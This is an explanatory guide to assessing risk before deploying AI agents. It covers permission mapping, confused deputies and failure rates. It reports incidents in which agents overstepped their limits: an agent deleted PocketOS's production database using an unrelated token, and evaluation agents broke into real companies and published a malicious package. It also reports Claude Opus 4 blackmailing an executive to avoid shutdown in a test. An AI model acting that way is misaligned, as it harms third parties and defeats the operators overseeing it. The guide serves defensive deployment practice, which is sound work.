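# Risk assessment before deploying AI agents: threat models, cascading failures and the decision to reject

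## What a deployment risk assessment has to answer

An organisation carries out a deployment risk assessment before it connects an AI agent to live systems such as customer databases, mailboxes or payment software. The assessor must answer three questions: what can go wrong if the agent itself fails, how far the damage would spread, and whether the agent's contribution would justify the risk that remains after safeguards. The organisation must be willing to reject the agent if that risk is too high, or the assessment cannot affect the decision.

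Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) drew on conversations with insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and startups for *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government. They concluded that anyone can now deploy an agent, but that whether an organisation should depends on its readiness to govern the agent and on finding a use where the reward justifies the risk. The organisation has to assess both before deployment, partly because agents can act too fast for a human reviewer to step in. At the startup PocketOS, an agent wiped the production database (the one live services run on) in nine seconds, according to ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*.

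### The basic terms

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses a working definition of a system that plans, decides and acts with some independence over several steps towards a user's goal. Reid and colleagues describe the mechanism as a loop in which a large language model (an AI model that reads and produces text) plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out through a tool, and the result goes back to the model as new input. They do not count a system without this loop as an agent. "Plans" here means producing output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it. Reid and colleagues make no claim about understanding or intent, and the same caution applies to saying that an agent "pursues" a goal.

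A wholesaler might connect an agent to its stock database and ordering software, both ordinary programs with no AI in them. The agent reads the stock levels, works out what is running low and places orders. IMDA describes how such a setup can fail when the agent hallucinates an inventory figure, meaning it produces a plausible number with no basis, and in later steps orders far too much or far too little stock. The ordering software accepts the order because it is in the right format and comes from an authorised account.

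The wholesaler is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the agent in its own systems. Another company, the developer, usually built the model. A *hazard* is anything in the setup that could cause harm, here the agent's ability to place orders of any size. A *threat model* is a written account of what could cause harm, how, and to whom. Security specialists usually use the term with an attacker in mind, and so does IMDA. In a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research on how people could lose control of AI systems, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) apply threat modelling to failures that need no attacker. A deployment assessment needs this wider sense of the term.

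*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Reid and colleagues allow that a deployer might therefore tolerate frequent failures if each does little damage. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the assessor has accounted for safeguards, such as the wholesaler's cap on order size and the requirement that a manager approve large orders. In IMDA's view, some always remains, and the deployer has to judge whether it is tolerable. A *cascade* is a failure in one component that causes failures in others, which cause more. For example, the wrong count leads to a wrong order, which fills the warehouse and leaves no room for goods that customers are waiting for.

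### Four causes of harm

Harm can start with misalignment, in which the agent pursues something other than what its developer or deployer intended. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies, describes an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. The agent might disable security updates because they force reboots. It would meet its target but leave the system open to intruders.

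In a malfunction, the agent stops working as intended without pursuing a rival goal, as when it makes up a stock figure. Stix and colleagues cite an odder case from the older models GPT-2 and GPT-3. When users asked what a certain string of characters referred to, the models explained the word "distribute". Stix and colleagues attribute this failure, which nobody had predicted, to the string's extreme rarity, and they expect such failures to stay unknown until they occur.

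An authorised user can misuse an agent even when it works exactly as designed. The joint guidance describes an agent that has broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch everywhere and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to, even though the insider's do not.

In the guidance's example of an outside attack, a procurement agent has wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An intruder compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. In the audit log, the intruder's actions look like a trusted agent doing its job, and the attack is detected late.

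Other lists make much the same distinctions. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle risk in agent products, reproduces a list with separate entries for attacks on an agent's external resources, mistaken tool calls, misaligned actions and use beyond the intended purpose. The last entry is broader than malicious misuse, since it would also cover an employee in a hurry who gives the agent a job it wasn't designed for.

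Stix and colleagues use "malfunction" for any failure of the agent to work as intended, including misalignment, and "pure malfunction" for failures without misalignment. They did this to reconcile the International AI Safety Report, which classifies loss of control as a malfunction, with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which attributes it to misalignment. Readers who use their report alongside sources that treat malfunction and misalignment as separate can easily count misalignment twice or miss it.

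### Why the assessment starts with the agent's own failure

Misalignment and malfunction are easy to overlook because they can occur in a firm with loyal staff and no intruder. Security teams already have methods for handling intruders and dishonest insiders, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations manage agents within those existing frameworks. IMDA's advice on threat modelling also deals with attackers. A deployer that relied only on this guidance could fail to consider what the agent might do on its own.

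There is also a practical reason, which is that an agent does harm through the access it has, whatever the cause. In the procurement example, the intruder approves payments through the agent's account. A misaligned agent trying to clear the approvals queue, or a malfunctioning one that misread the invoices, could approve the same payments through the same account. In each case the finance system receives the same valid request and pays out. An assessor who has worked out the consequences of a run of wrongful approvals can therefore reuse most of that work when assessing attacks. Stix and colleagues also list misuse and hostile inputs among the mechanisms that could cause misalignment or malfunction.

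The estimate of likelihood does not carry over from malfunctions to attacks. A malfunction affects whichever payment the agent is handling, while an attacker picks the largest one, studies the safeguards and tries again after a failure. A check that catches most stray errors may therefore stop very few attacks, so the deployer still needs a security assessment alongside this one.

Under the EU's AI Act, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets it, the main duty on misuse for deployers of high-risk systems (the Act's category for more sensitive uses) is to take measures to use the system according to its instructions. The Act does not require them to anticipate that someone might hijack an agent for other ends.

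### Testing a model is a different job

A deployer has to assess risk even when the developer's test results are good, because the consequences of a malfunction depend on the deployment context, meaning the agent's use and the environment in which it works. Stix and colleagues give the example of two military organisations, one that uses an AI system only to scan and transliterate archival documents and another that uses one in a targeting system. Suppose both run the same model, with the same test results. A misread character in the archive has to be corrected, while a comparable error in targeting can kill people, even if a malfunction is no more likely there.

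A model's safety tests help the assessor estimate likelihood but are almost no help with severity. Even for likelihood, their results transfer poorly to actual deployments. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of agents in small and medium-sized firms, found that the choice of model mattered far less than a configuration decision the firm had probably never consciously made. The study's explanation is that vendors specify tasks precisely when they evaluate a model, whereas a firm may describe the job in a sentence. This is a single dataset from deployments with few resources, and the effect could be smaller at a bank with its own engineering team, although large firms also write vague instructions.

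Agents may also behave differently during an evaluation, as the joint guidance warns. Reid and colleagues add that tests often measure whether an agent *can* succeed under given conditions, while many uses require it to succeed consistently over repeated trials. A good result is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one, but the tests are still useful. If a model often calls the wrong tool under tidy test conditions, the deployer has little reason to expect it to do better in a messier setting.

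Even with better tests, the decision to release an agent still requires judgement. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke unsafe behaviour, can expose a danger. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) argues that somebody must then judge whether the risk is acceptable, whether mitigations exist, and whether the organisation has the controls to enforce its own release decision.

### Who does the assessing, and what each party can see

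The deployer has to lead the risk assessment because it knows what the agent's actions will affect. The model developer knows how it trained the model, what its tests found and which known weaknesses remain. But it normally doesn't know how the wholesaler's ordering software works, or how a full warehouse affects the wholesaler's customers.

The deployer may also not know what information the agent relies on, what the agent infers from conversations or how the data is stored, particularly if it buys the agent from a supplier. IMDA advises deployers to ask for disclosures on capabilities and data handling, and for technical features such as logs of the agent's tool calls. If the supplier cannot provide them, the deployer should consider choosing another product, building its own or narrowing the use, for instance by keeping sensitive data away from the agent. The deployer remains accountable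 for what the agent does, even when platform, tool and application suppliers stand between it and the developer, or when it builds its own agent and fills several of these roles itself.

The joint guidance divides responsibilities in a similar way. It addresses secure design mainly to developers, and testing and evaluation to developers and vendors. It assigns threat modelling of the actual deployment, gradual roll-out and monitoring to vendors and operators. "Operator" here means roughly what other sources call the deployer.

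The deployer also needs to decide who is responsible for each part of the work. In a case study published by IMDA, PwC Singapore describes an agent system that drafts sections of internal reports. A use case owner confirms that the use is appropriate and stays accountable for it. A technology risk team helps assess the risks and advises on controls, a separate unit builds and monitors the application, and subject specialists review each draft before anyone relies on it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants similar questions settled before deployment, including who approves the agent's access and who can stop it.

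An outside reviewer sees only what the deployer and its suppliers hand over, which is usually less than either of them knows. But the reviewer has no project to protect, which matters because whoever sets the terms of an assessment can bias it. *agent-risk* (2026), which proposes a method for assessing changes to agents, warns that a deployer could choose a definition of loss or a safety margin that favours approval. It recommends declaring the definitions and the decision rule before reading any results, and a reviewer can check from the dates that this was done. The joint guidance offers little on outside review beyond recommending regular third-party reviews of architectures with high privileges.

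### What the assessment produces, and in what order

A finished assessment consists of a map, a set of scenarios, estimates, a list of safeguards and a signed decision. The decision can differ between the agent's possible tasks. Dayos, an enterprise software company, scored every type of internal IT ticket before it let an agent handle them, asking how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now resolves about 60% of tickets by itself, including password resets and similar requests. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. IMDA's account of the case reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence costs but no error rates, so it illustrates the method but does not show that Dayos sorted the tickets correctly.

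In interim advice of 20 August 2026 the NCSC told organisations to ask first how much autonomy a system actually needs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. If a fixed script would do the job, there may be no agent to assess. Otherwise the deployer writes down what counts as a loss and what result would lead it to refuse, and then works through these steps:

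1. Map what the agent can reach and change: the deployment context, the connections available to the agent and the permissions that go with them.
2. Assume that the agent fails, through misalignment or through malfunction, without waiting for proof that it will.
3. Write scenarios. Each one runs from the failure, through an action the agent is able to take, to the systems affected and the resulting loss.
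4. Estimate how likely each scenario is, how far the failure would spread through AI and non-AI systems, and what it would cost.
5. Credit the safeguards, each only as far as the evidence for it goes. What is left is the residual risk.
6. Accept, narrow or reject the deployment, and have the accountable person sign. Stix and colleagues would repeat the review at set intervals and whenever the risk profile changes, so a new database connection sends the assessor back to the map.

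## Mapping what the agent can reach and change

The map shows which systems an agent could change if it failed. Stix and colleagues recommend starting from an agent's surroundings because researchers disagree about which capabilities would let an AI system escape human control, and at what level they become dangerous. Even without agreement on those questions, a deployer can check whether the agent's account can delete customer records. Their framework covers the deployment context, *affordances* (resources and connections through which an agent could affect the world, such as internet access or a database link) and *permissions* (authorisations to act through an affordance).

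### Is the deployment high-stakes?

The assessor begins by describing the use and the environment specifically enough for a reviewer to check, such as "orders stock from 40 suppliers through the live ordering software, including overnight" rather than "purchasing support."

Stix and colleagues call a deployment context high-stakes if a malfunction there can reasonably be expected to have severe effects and the setting has features, such as high complexity or little time to respond, that make a malfunction likely to escalate into a cascade nobody can stop. Suppose the wholesaler's suppliers ship each afternoon, so staff have all morning to cancel a bad overnight order. A mistake could be expensive, but it would probably not escalate. If the suppliers dispatched goods within minutes and the agent also paid the invoices, staff would lose most of that time.

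They give critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development as examples of high-stakes settings. The list is a starting point with thin support, since they drew the first two from a handful of hypothetical scenarios in the literature and the third from the attention that AI companies and researchers pay to it.

A commercial deployer also needs a lower bar for "severe". Stix and colleagues focus on harm on a national scale or worse. They place a real case in which an AI system deleted an entire database below their threshold, but a similar loss could close a small company. The deployer might therefore count as severe any failure that would threaten the firm's survival, injure someone or seriously harm its customers. Stix and colleagues advise assessing how failures could cascade through connected systems even if the context falls below the bar. They would rule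 out a few contexts, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefit.

### Questions for each affordance and permission

For each affordance, the assessor first asks whether the task needs it. The wholesaler's agent does not need an email account if the ordering software already notifies suppliers.

If the task does need the affordance, Stix and colleagues propose that the assessor consider every action it could enable and the harm each could do, then use permissions to limit the affordance. In their example, an agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials could allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges. A deployer might grant this access only so that the agent can set up test servers.

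Nobody can list every action an agent could take with an open-ended ability such as running code or browsing the web. A practical substitute is to assume the agent could do anything its accounts allow.

Permissions and affordances need separate entries because either can change without the other. In an example from Stix and colleagues, an agent can reach a social media site to read posts but lacks permission to publish. Another agent has permission to publish but no connection to the site. That permission has no effect until someone adds the connection, perhaps a year later and without knowing the permission exists.

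An instruction to an agent does not limit its permissions. Stix and colleagues cite a case where a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option, and it made a purchase, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before buying anything. The map should record that such an agent can buy things, and the assessor can consider later how much its training reduces the likelihood of a purchase without consent.

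The assessor asks that each permission be limited to what the task requires, which is known as the principle of least privilege. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples of overly broad permissions: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The assessor then weighs the benefit of each permission against the loss of human oversight. For instance, an agent with permission to run any code on a machine can do so without the user's knowledge.

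Stix and colleagues also ask whether a more capable future system could manipulate a poorly informed user into granting it more access. An agent can also gain access without manipulation, for example when it reports that it needs another folder to finish a job and a busy administrator approves the request. The map should therefore include the people who can grant access.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that all these limits reduce what the agent can do, and they expect economic pressure to loosen the limits. Recording the reason for each limit helps whoever later wants to remove it see what it was preventing.

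### Drawing the map

A good first draft of the map follows the agent's intended workflow. *Securing Agentic AI*, an addendum to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's (CSA) guidelines on AI systems, recommends mapping the workflow to find points that an attacker could exploit. The law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *Singapore CSA's Addendum on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), lists the related steps: assessing how autonomous the system is, identifying the risks that come with the agent's capabilities, and adding controls.

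At each step of the wholesaler's ordering process, the assessor records which tool the agent uses, which account the tool runs under and what that account can change. The assessor also asks what a wrong output would do at that step with no attacker involved, because this assessment covers the agent's own failures.

A workflow drawn from the task description contains only the connections that somebody meant the agent to use. To find the others, the assessor can draw a directed graph, a diagram of points (nodes) joined by one-way arrows (edges). The nodes are agents, tools, data stores, people, outside services and credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that prove an identity to software. An arrow from one node to another has one of these labels:

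- "Can write to": the first node can change or delete what the second one holds.
- "Can instruct": the second node acts on what the first one sends it.
- "Can act as": the first node can use the second one's identity, with all the authority attached to it.

Some arrows are easy to miss. If the agent can read a file that contains a password, it can use the password, so the map needs a "can act as" arrow even if the task has nothing to do with that file. According to the joint guidance, some tools can send instructions back to the model, so arrows between an agent and a tool often run in both directions. Even a tool that only looks up delivery dates may need a "can instruct" arrow pointing at the agent.

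The assessor should map people in the same way. If a manager approves 200 orders every morning without opening them, the agent can in effect instruct the manager. If the deployment involves sensitive data, the assessor should also add a "can read" label, since an agent that can read customer records and send email could leak the records without changing anything.

### Computing effective permissions

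An agent's *effective permissions* are everything it can do by combining its tools, credentials and connections, whether or not anyone intended it. The joint guidance warns that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated, which can turn a minor error into a major one. A list of the permissions the deployer granted directly will not show these chains.

Once the map exists, it is simple to compute which nodes the agent can reach. The computation starts with a set that contains only the agent, R₀ = {agent}. Each new set Rₖ₊₁ consists of Rₖ plus every node that an arrow reaches from a node in Rₖ. The computation stops when a round adds nothing new, so that Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ. The labels on the arrows then show what the agent could do at each node in the final set.

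Suppose the wholesaler gives its agent a reporting tool for saving sales queries. A nightly job runs all the saved queries to refresh the managers' charts. The map has five nodes and four arrows:

| From | Arrow | To | Why the arrow exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | can instruct | Reporting tool | The agent saves queries through the tool |
| Reporting tool | can instruct | Nightly job | The job runs every saved query |
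| Nightly job | can act as | Administrator account | An engineer set up the job with the administrator's password |
| Administrator account | can write to | Production database | Administrators maintain the database |

The first round adds the reporting tool, the second the nightly job, the third the administrator account and the fourth the production database. A fifth round adds nothing. The agent's official permissions list has one entry, "save reports". But a database query can delete records as well as count them, and the nightly job would run a deletion with the administrator's authority. Reviewers who checked only whether the agent has a login for the production database would correctly record that it does not, and would miss this route.

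The wholesaler can fix this by giving the nightly job a read-only account. The charts still work and the agent keeps its reporting tool, but a saved query can no longer change the database. The agent's own permissions stay the same, so a deployer who checked only those would probably have missed this fix. The assessor then repeats the computation, because removing an arrow closes only the paths that pass through it. If the agent could also read a file containing the administrator's password, it could still reach the database.

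This method shows what is possible but not how likely it is. It treats every arrow as fully open, although a reporting tool, for example, might reject any query that changes data. The assessor can remove that arrow if a test has confirmed that the tool does this. The method also overstates what the agent can do when an action needs two things. If a payment requires approval from two managers, a path to one of them is not enough, so the assessor has to check whether the agent can influence both.

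In a firm with old and loosely managed accounts, the agent may be able to reach nearly every system. The assessor can then start with the paths that lead to irreversible actions, such as a payment or a permanent deletion.

### The confused deputy

The assessor also has to map what can reach the agent. In the procurement scenario from the joint guidance, the organisation gives the agent broad access to reduce friction. An intruder then compromises a minor tool and uses carefully written requests to make the agent do things that an ordinary user could not.

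The agent here is a *confused deputy*, a trusted program that someone uses to do what they are not allowed to do themselves. The finance system correctly identifies the agent's account and confirms that the account may approve payments, but it does not check whether the person or tool behind the request has the same authority.

On the map, the path runs from the minor tool to the agent ("can instruct") and from the agent to the payment account ("can act as"). To find similar paths, the assessor lists everyone and everything that can instruct the agent, then identifies which of the agent's effective permissions each one lacks. Those are the permissions each gains by going through the agent.

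At the wholesaler, a trainee who is not allowed to place orders can still order stock by sending messages to the agent. Even a well-meant message asking the agent to "sort out the shortage" could lead to a large order that nobody with authority had approved.

The deployer can narrow the agent's authority or have the receiving system check whether the original requester is authorized. The second option keeps the agent more useful, but it works only if each request includes the requester's identity. If the agent does everything under one account, a finance system cannot distinguish a trainee's request from a purchasing manager's.

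### The PocketOS deletion

The procurement case is a constructed scenario, but on 24 April 2026 a real agent that also had too much authority deleted PocketOS's production database, with no intruder involved. PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mainly car rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

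The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which developers use to try out changes away from live data. By his account, it encountered a credential mismatch and, without being asked to delete anything, tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

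The agent used a token from a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it could also be used to delete production data. The volume contained its own backups, and the most recent copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

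Railway recovered the database, although that post alone suggests that three months of data might be gone for good. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full, and reproduces a post of 27 April in which Crane confirms the recovery. The lasting harm was therefore the disruption and the repair work. Before the recovery, Crane had expected reconciling the billing records alone to take weeks.

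Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that every token therefore had full authority. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, including ones tied to a single project and environment. He conceded that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access.

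Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was defending its product, so both have an interest in the answer. But their accounts overlap more than they first seem to. The ordinary tokens that Abdelwahab describes differ in how much of an account they cover, and he mentions none that is limited to domain changes. A token restricted to staging would have protected the live database, though one restricted to production might still have allowed the deletion.

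Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published the reply, in which the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The token's authority and the deletion are much better established, since Crane and Railway agree on both.

The incident can be mapped with two arrows, one showing that the agent could act as the token and the other that the token could write to the production volume. A workflow map of the staging task would have included neither. Finding the token would not have been enough, because Crane knew it existed and believed that it only managed domains. The assessor has to establish what a credential can do, regardless of what its creator intended.

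The assessor must also check which interface the agent uses. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through the API, the interface that other programs use, took effect immediately. A Railway employee explained this difference in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum about a volume deleted on 13 April. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the API as well.

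Before that change, someone who knew only the dashboard could easily have marked the deletion as reversible. Each arrow should therefore show whether anyone can undo the action and how quickly it takes effect, because both affect the estimate of how far a failure would spread.

### Common errors

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against sharing keys among several agents, mainly because an intruder who steals one can impersonate a trusted agent. Sharing also increases the damage an agent can do without an intruder. If a reporting agent and a refund agent use the same key, the reporting agent can issue refunds. The deployer may not be able to tell from the logs which agent acted, and cannot cancel the key to stop one agent without also stopping the other.

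Another mistake is to review permissions only at launch, as the organisation in the procurement scenario does. Other agents gradually begin to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions. This creates new "can instruct" arrows even though no administrator has changed a setting, so the map made at launch is no longer accurate.

A similar problem can arise when software checks a permission only at start-up and then reuses the result. In another scenario from the joint guidance, an organisation connects an outside scheduling component to an agent that sorts customer support tickets. An intruder compromises the component, and the agent, still relying on its stored authorisations, calls sensitive account functions that should have required a fresh check for each request. Because the organisation has not separated its agents properly, the intruder then reaches the ones that handle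 billing and refunds.

For each backup, the assessor should check whether any identity that can delete the original data can also delete the copy. If so, one failure can destroy both. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite for every customer, and that the deletion had made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable. He does not say which copy Railway used for the recovery. For more than a day after the deletion, Crane did not know whether a recent copy existed. A deployer should not count on a backup that it has never tried to restore.

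The hardest connections to map are those that nobody recorded. They include forgotten tokens, outside components that come with their own privileges, and sub-agents that some agents create while they work. Interviews will not reveal all of these connections, because the people involved may not know about them. The assessor can look for stored credentials everywhere the agent can read, and can ask the owner of each important system to explain every account that has logged in during the past few months. If the owner cannot explain an account, the deployer should close it or keep it on the map, listed with its full authority, until someone finds out what it does.

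## Which failures to assume, and how often they happen

After mapping the agent's access, the assessor assumes that the agent has already failed and works out what it could do with that access. The assessor separately estimates how often the agent will fail, because the evidence for that is much weaker. The wholesaler can find out today whether its ordering software would accept an order for 40,000 units, but nobody can say with much confidence how often the agent will try to place one. An assessor who starts with likelihood can also stop too early by dismissing a failure as improbable.

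The failure that starts a scenario is the *trigger*, which is either misalignment or malfunction. The two estimates combine as follows:

yearly frequency of harm = trigger frequency × probability of harm given the trigger

Suppose the agent acts on an invented stock figure 20 times a year, and one in ten of those errors produces an order large enough to block the warehouse. The wholesaler can then expect two blocked warehouses a year. A model that made half as many of these errors would reduce this to one. With the original model, a cap on order size that stopped nine in ten of the oversized orders would reduce it to 0.2, or one every five years. The wholesaler can check the cap by submitting test orders.

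The probability of harm should be estimated separately for each trigger, since it can differ even when the agent's access is the same. An agent that has misread a number will probably stop when the software refuses its order, but one pursuing the wrong target may try again. In a limited number of replays, Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos 5 often tried a similar action after one was blocked, while the older Claude Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking.

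### Will every agent eventually fail?

Stix and colleagues argue that a future AI system with enough ability and access to escape human control would do so only if misalignment or a pure malfunction triggered it, and that deployers cannot rule out such a trigger in advance. Researchers might one day solve misalignment, but to rule out pure malfunctions, a developer would have to show that something nobody has thought of will never occur during the system's service life, which Stix and colleagues consider extraordinarily difficult. They apply the precautionary principle and conclude that society should assume the failure will occur. Whenever the system's abilities, access or use change, developers would have to reconsider whether they can rule out a trigger.

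The argument shows that nobody can prove the probability is zero. That is a long way from showing that failure is nearly certain, and "eventually" could mean next month or next century. If an agent has the same chance p of failing each month, and the months are independent, its chance of failing at least once in m months is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. The result depends heavily on p:

| Chance of failure per month | Within one year | Within ten years |
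|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 11% |
| 1% | 11% | 70% |
| 5% | 46% | 99.8% |

At 0.1% a month, the agent will most likely run for ten years without this failure, and most firms would replace it long before then. If a deployer runs 100 such agents and they fail independently, the chance of at least one failure in the first year is 70%.

Failure is not certain, even over unlimited time, if the failure rate falls quickly enough. If an agent has a 1% chance of failing in its first year and that chance halves every year, its chance of ever failing is only about 2%. In practice, a model update or a new connection could push the rate back up, which is a good reason to take such changes seriously.

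Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they give no probabilities. Their argument is better supported for small failures than for the disasters they had in mind, since agents already invent figures and call the wrong tools. A deployer can accept the argument as a reason to work out the consequences of failure without setting the probability of failure to 100% in the calculation.

### What agents have done in tests

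Some of the best-known evidence comes from experiments designed to provoke misalignment. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In one scenario, an agent with access to company email learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. The researchers had closed off the harmless ways for the agent to reach its goal, and they knew of no such case in real use. The experiment shows that the behaviour is possible, but the 96% rate applies only to that scenario.

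A year later there were cases involving real companies. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations. These were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told the agent that it had no internet access. Because of a misconfiguration, it did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the agents reached:

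- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. The agent used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure.
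- In one run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to a third party's system and read one person's private information.

A similar incident occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models on two simulated networks. It deliberately carried out the 122 runs with internet access and without the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious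 code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but the rate varied widely between models. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, out of 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, accounted for the other, out of 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models had none in 44 runs. The 8% average is probably wrong for any single model.

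Newer models do not always do better. In September, UK AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. However, OpenAI describes Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

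Both results can be right, because office coding and hacking exercises put an agent in very different situations. A firm that wants a coding assistant should probably give more weight to the coding result, while allowing for OpenAI's stake in it. UK AISI's test is closer to the work a security agent would do.

### Misalignment, malfunction or misconfiguration

A *misconfiguration* is a mistake people make when setting up an agent's access or instructions. It can greatly increase the probability that a trigger causes harm, but it is not itself a trigger because the failure lies outside the agent. In Anthropic's evaluations, attacks on practice machines became attacks on companies because of the open connection. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

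Within two months, Anthropic changed its account of what caused the incidents. In July it said they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed about their surroundings. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed them to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. In September Anthropic described those issues as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a task. It also withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, because those claims rested on what the models had written.

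The September assessment has better evidence behind it. Anthropic's researchers restarted the models at chosen points in the incidents and changed the information they saw. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's system in about 69% of unaltered reruns. Adding a record showing that the company was years old made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the figure to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model read information without changing anything. A firm prohibition in the user's instructions reduced the figure to zero, so clearer instructions might well have prevented that incident.

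Stronger signs that it was on the real internet would have been a less reliable fix for Mythos 5. They made it acknowledge possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This makes misalignment a more convincing explanation for its behavior than misunderstanding. After a failure, a deployer can use the same method by changing one condition at a time and rerunning the agent to see which change prevents the harm.

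Some incidents have several causes. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, which made the exercise unsolvable. It tried to abandon the task, but a misconfiguration in the testing software stopped it. It then broke into the third party's system, and over the whole run it tried seven more times to give up. Someone sorting incidents by cause could file this one under malfunction, misconfiguration or misalignment.

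UK AISI also lists its own mistakes among the causes. In some runs, faulty instructions implied that no solution existed within the permitted scope. The agents were also not specifically told not to use the open internet against real people, though OpenAI notes that the task prompt identified the permitted networks and named several systems as out of scope. But misconfiguration does not explain every case, because in some runs an agent went out of scope even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

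A deployment assessment should list the trigger and the misconfiguration separately. Otherwise the deployer may close an open connection, record the problem as solved, and keep an agent that behaves the same way the next time somebody leaves a connection open.

### Six incidents in 141,006 runs

The Anthropic review has already produced a misleading statistic. In a report on US guidance about agents that take significant actions nobody directed, Lebanon24 repeats a claim that one laboratory found only six incidents in 141,006 evaluations. Anthropic's July disclosure, the source of the number, counts six runs from three incidents. Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500.

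That figure is a poor estimate of how often agents fail, because the 141,006 runs were those in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic does not say how many had a working connection, and a run without one could not have led to a break-in at a real company. Among runs with a working connection, the rate may have been much higher.

Anthropic's first search also missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. This brings the total to seven runs, but the seventh was not among the original 141,006. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records of model training and of tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, which is nearly 3,000 times lower than the first rate, almost entirely because of what Anthropic counted as a run.

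Neither rate applies to the wholesaler. Anthropic's agents had instructions to attack something, had no cyber safeguards, and worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run that went wrong. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But the wholesaler's agent has access to live systems in every run, whereas the evaluation agents had it by accident. The wider search also began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would probably have missed an agent that did harm inside a closed system.

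The incidents show that an agent can break into a real organisation without anyone intending it to, and that a specialist developer can overlook this for months. That is good reason to include the failure in an assessment, but the incidents are not enough to estimate how often it happens.

### What a clean test record proves

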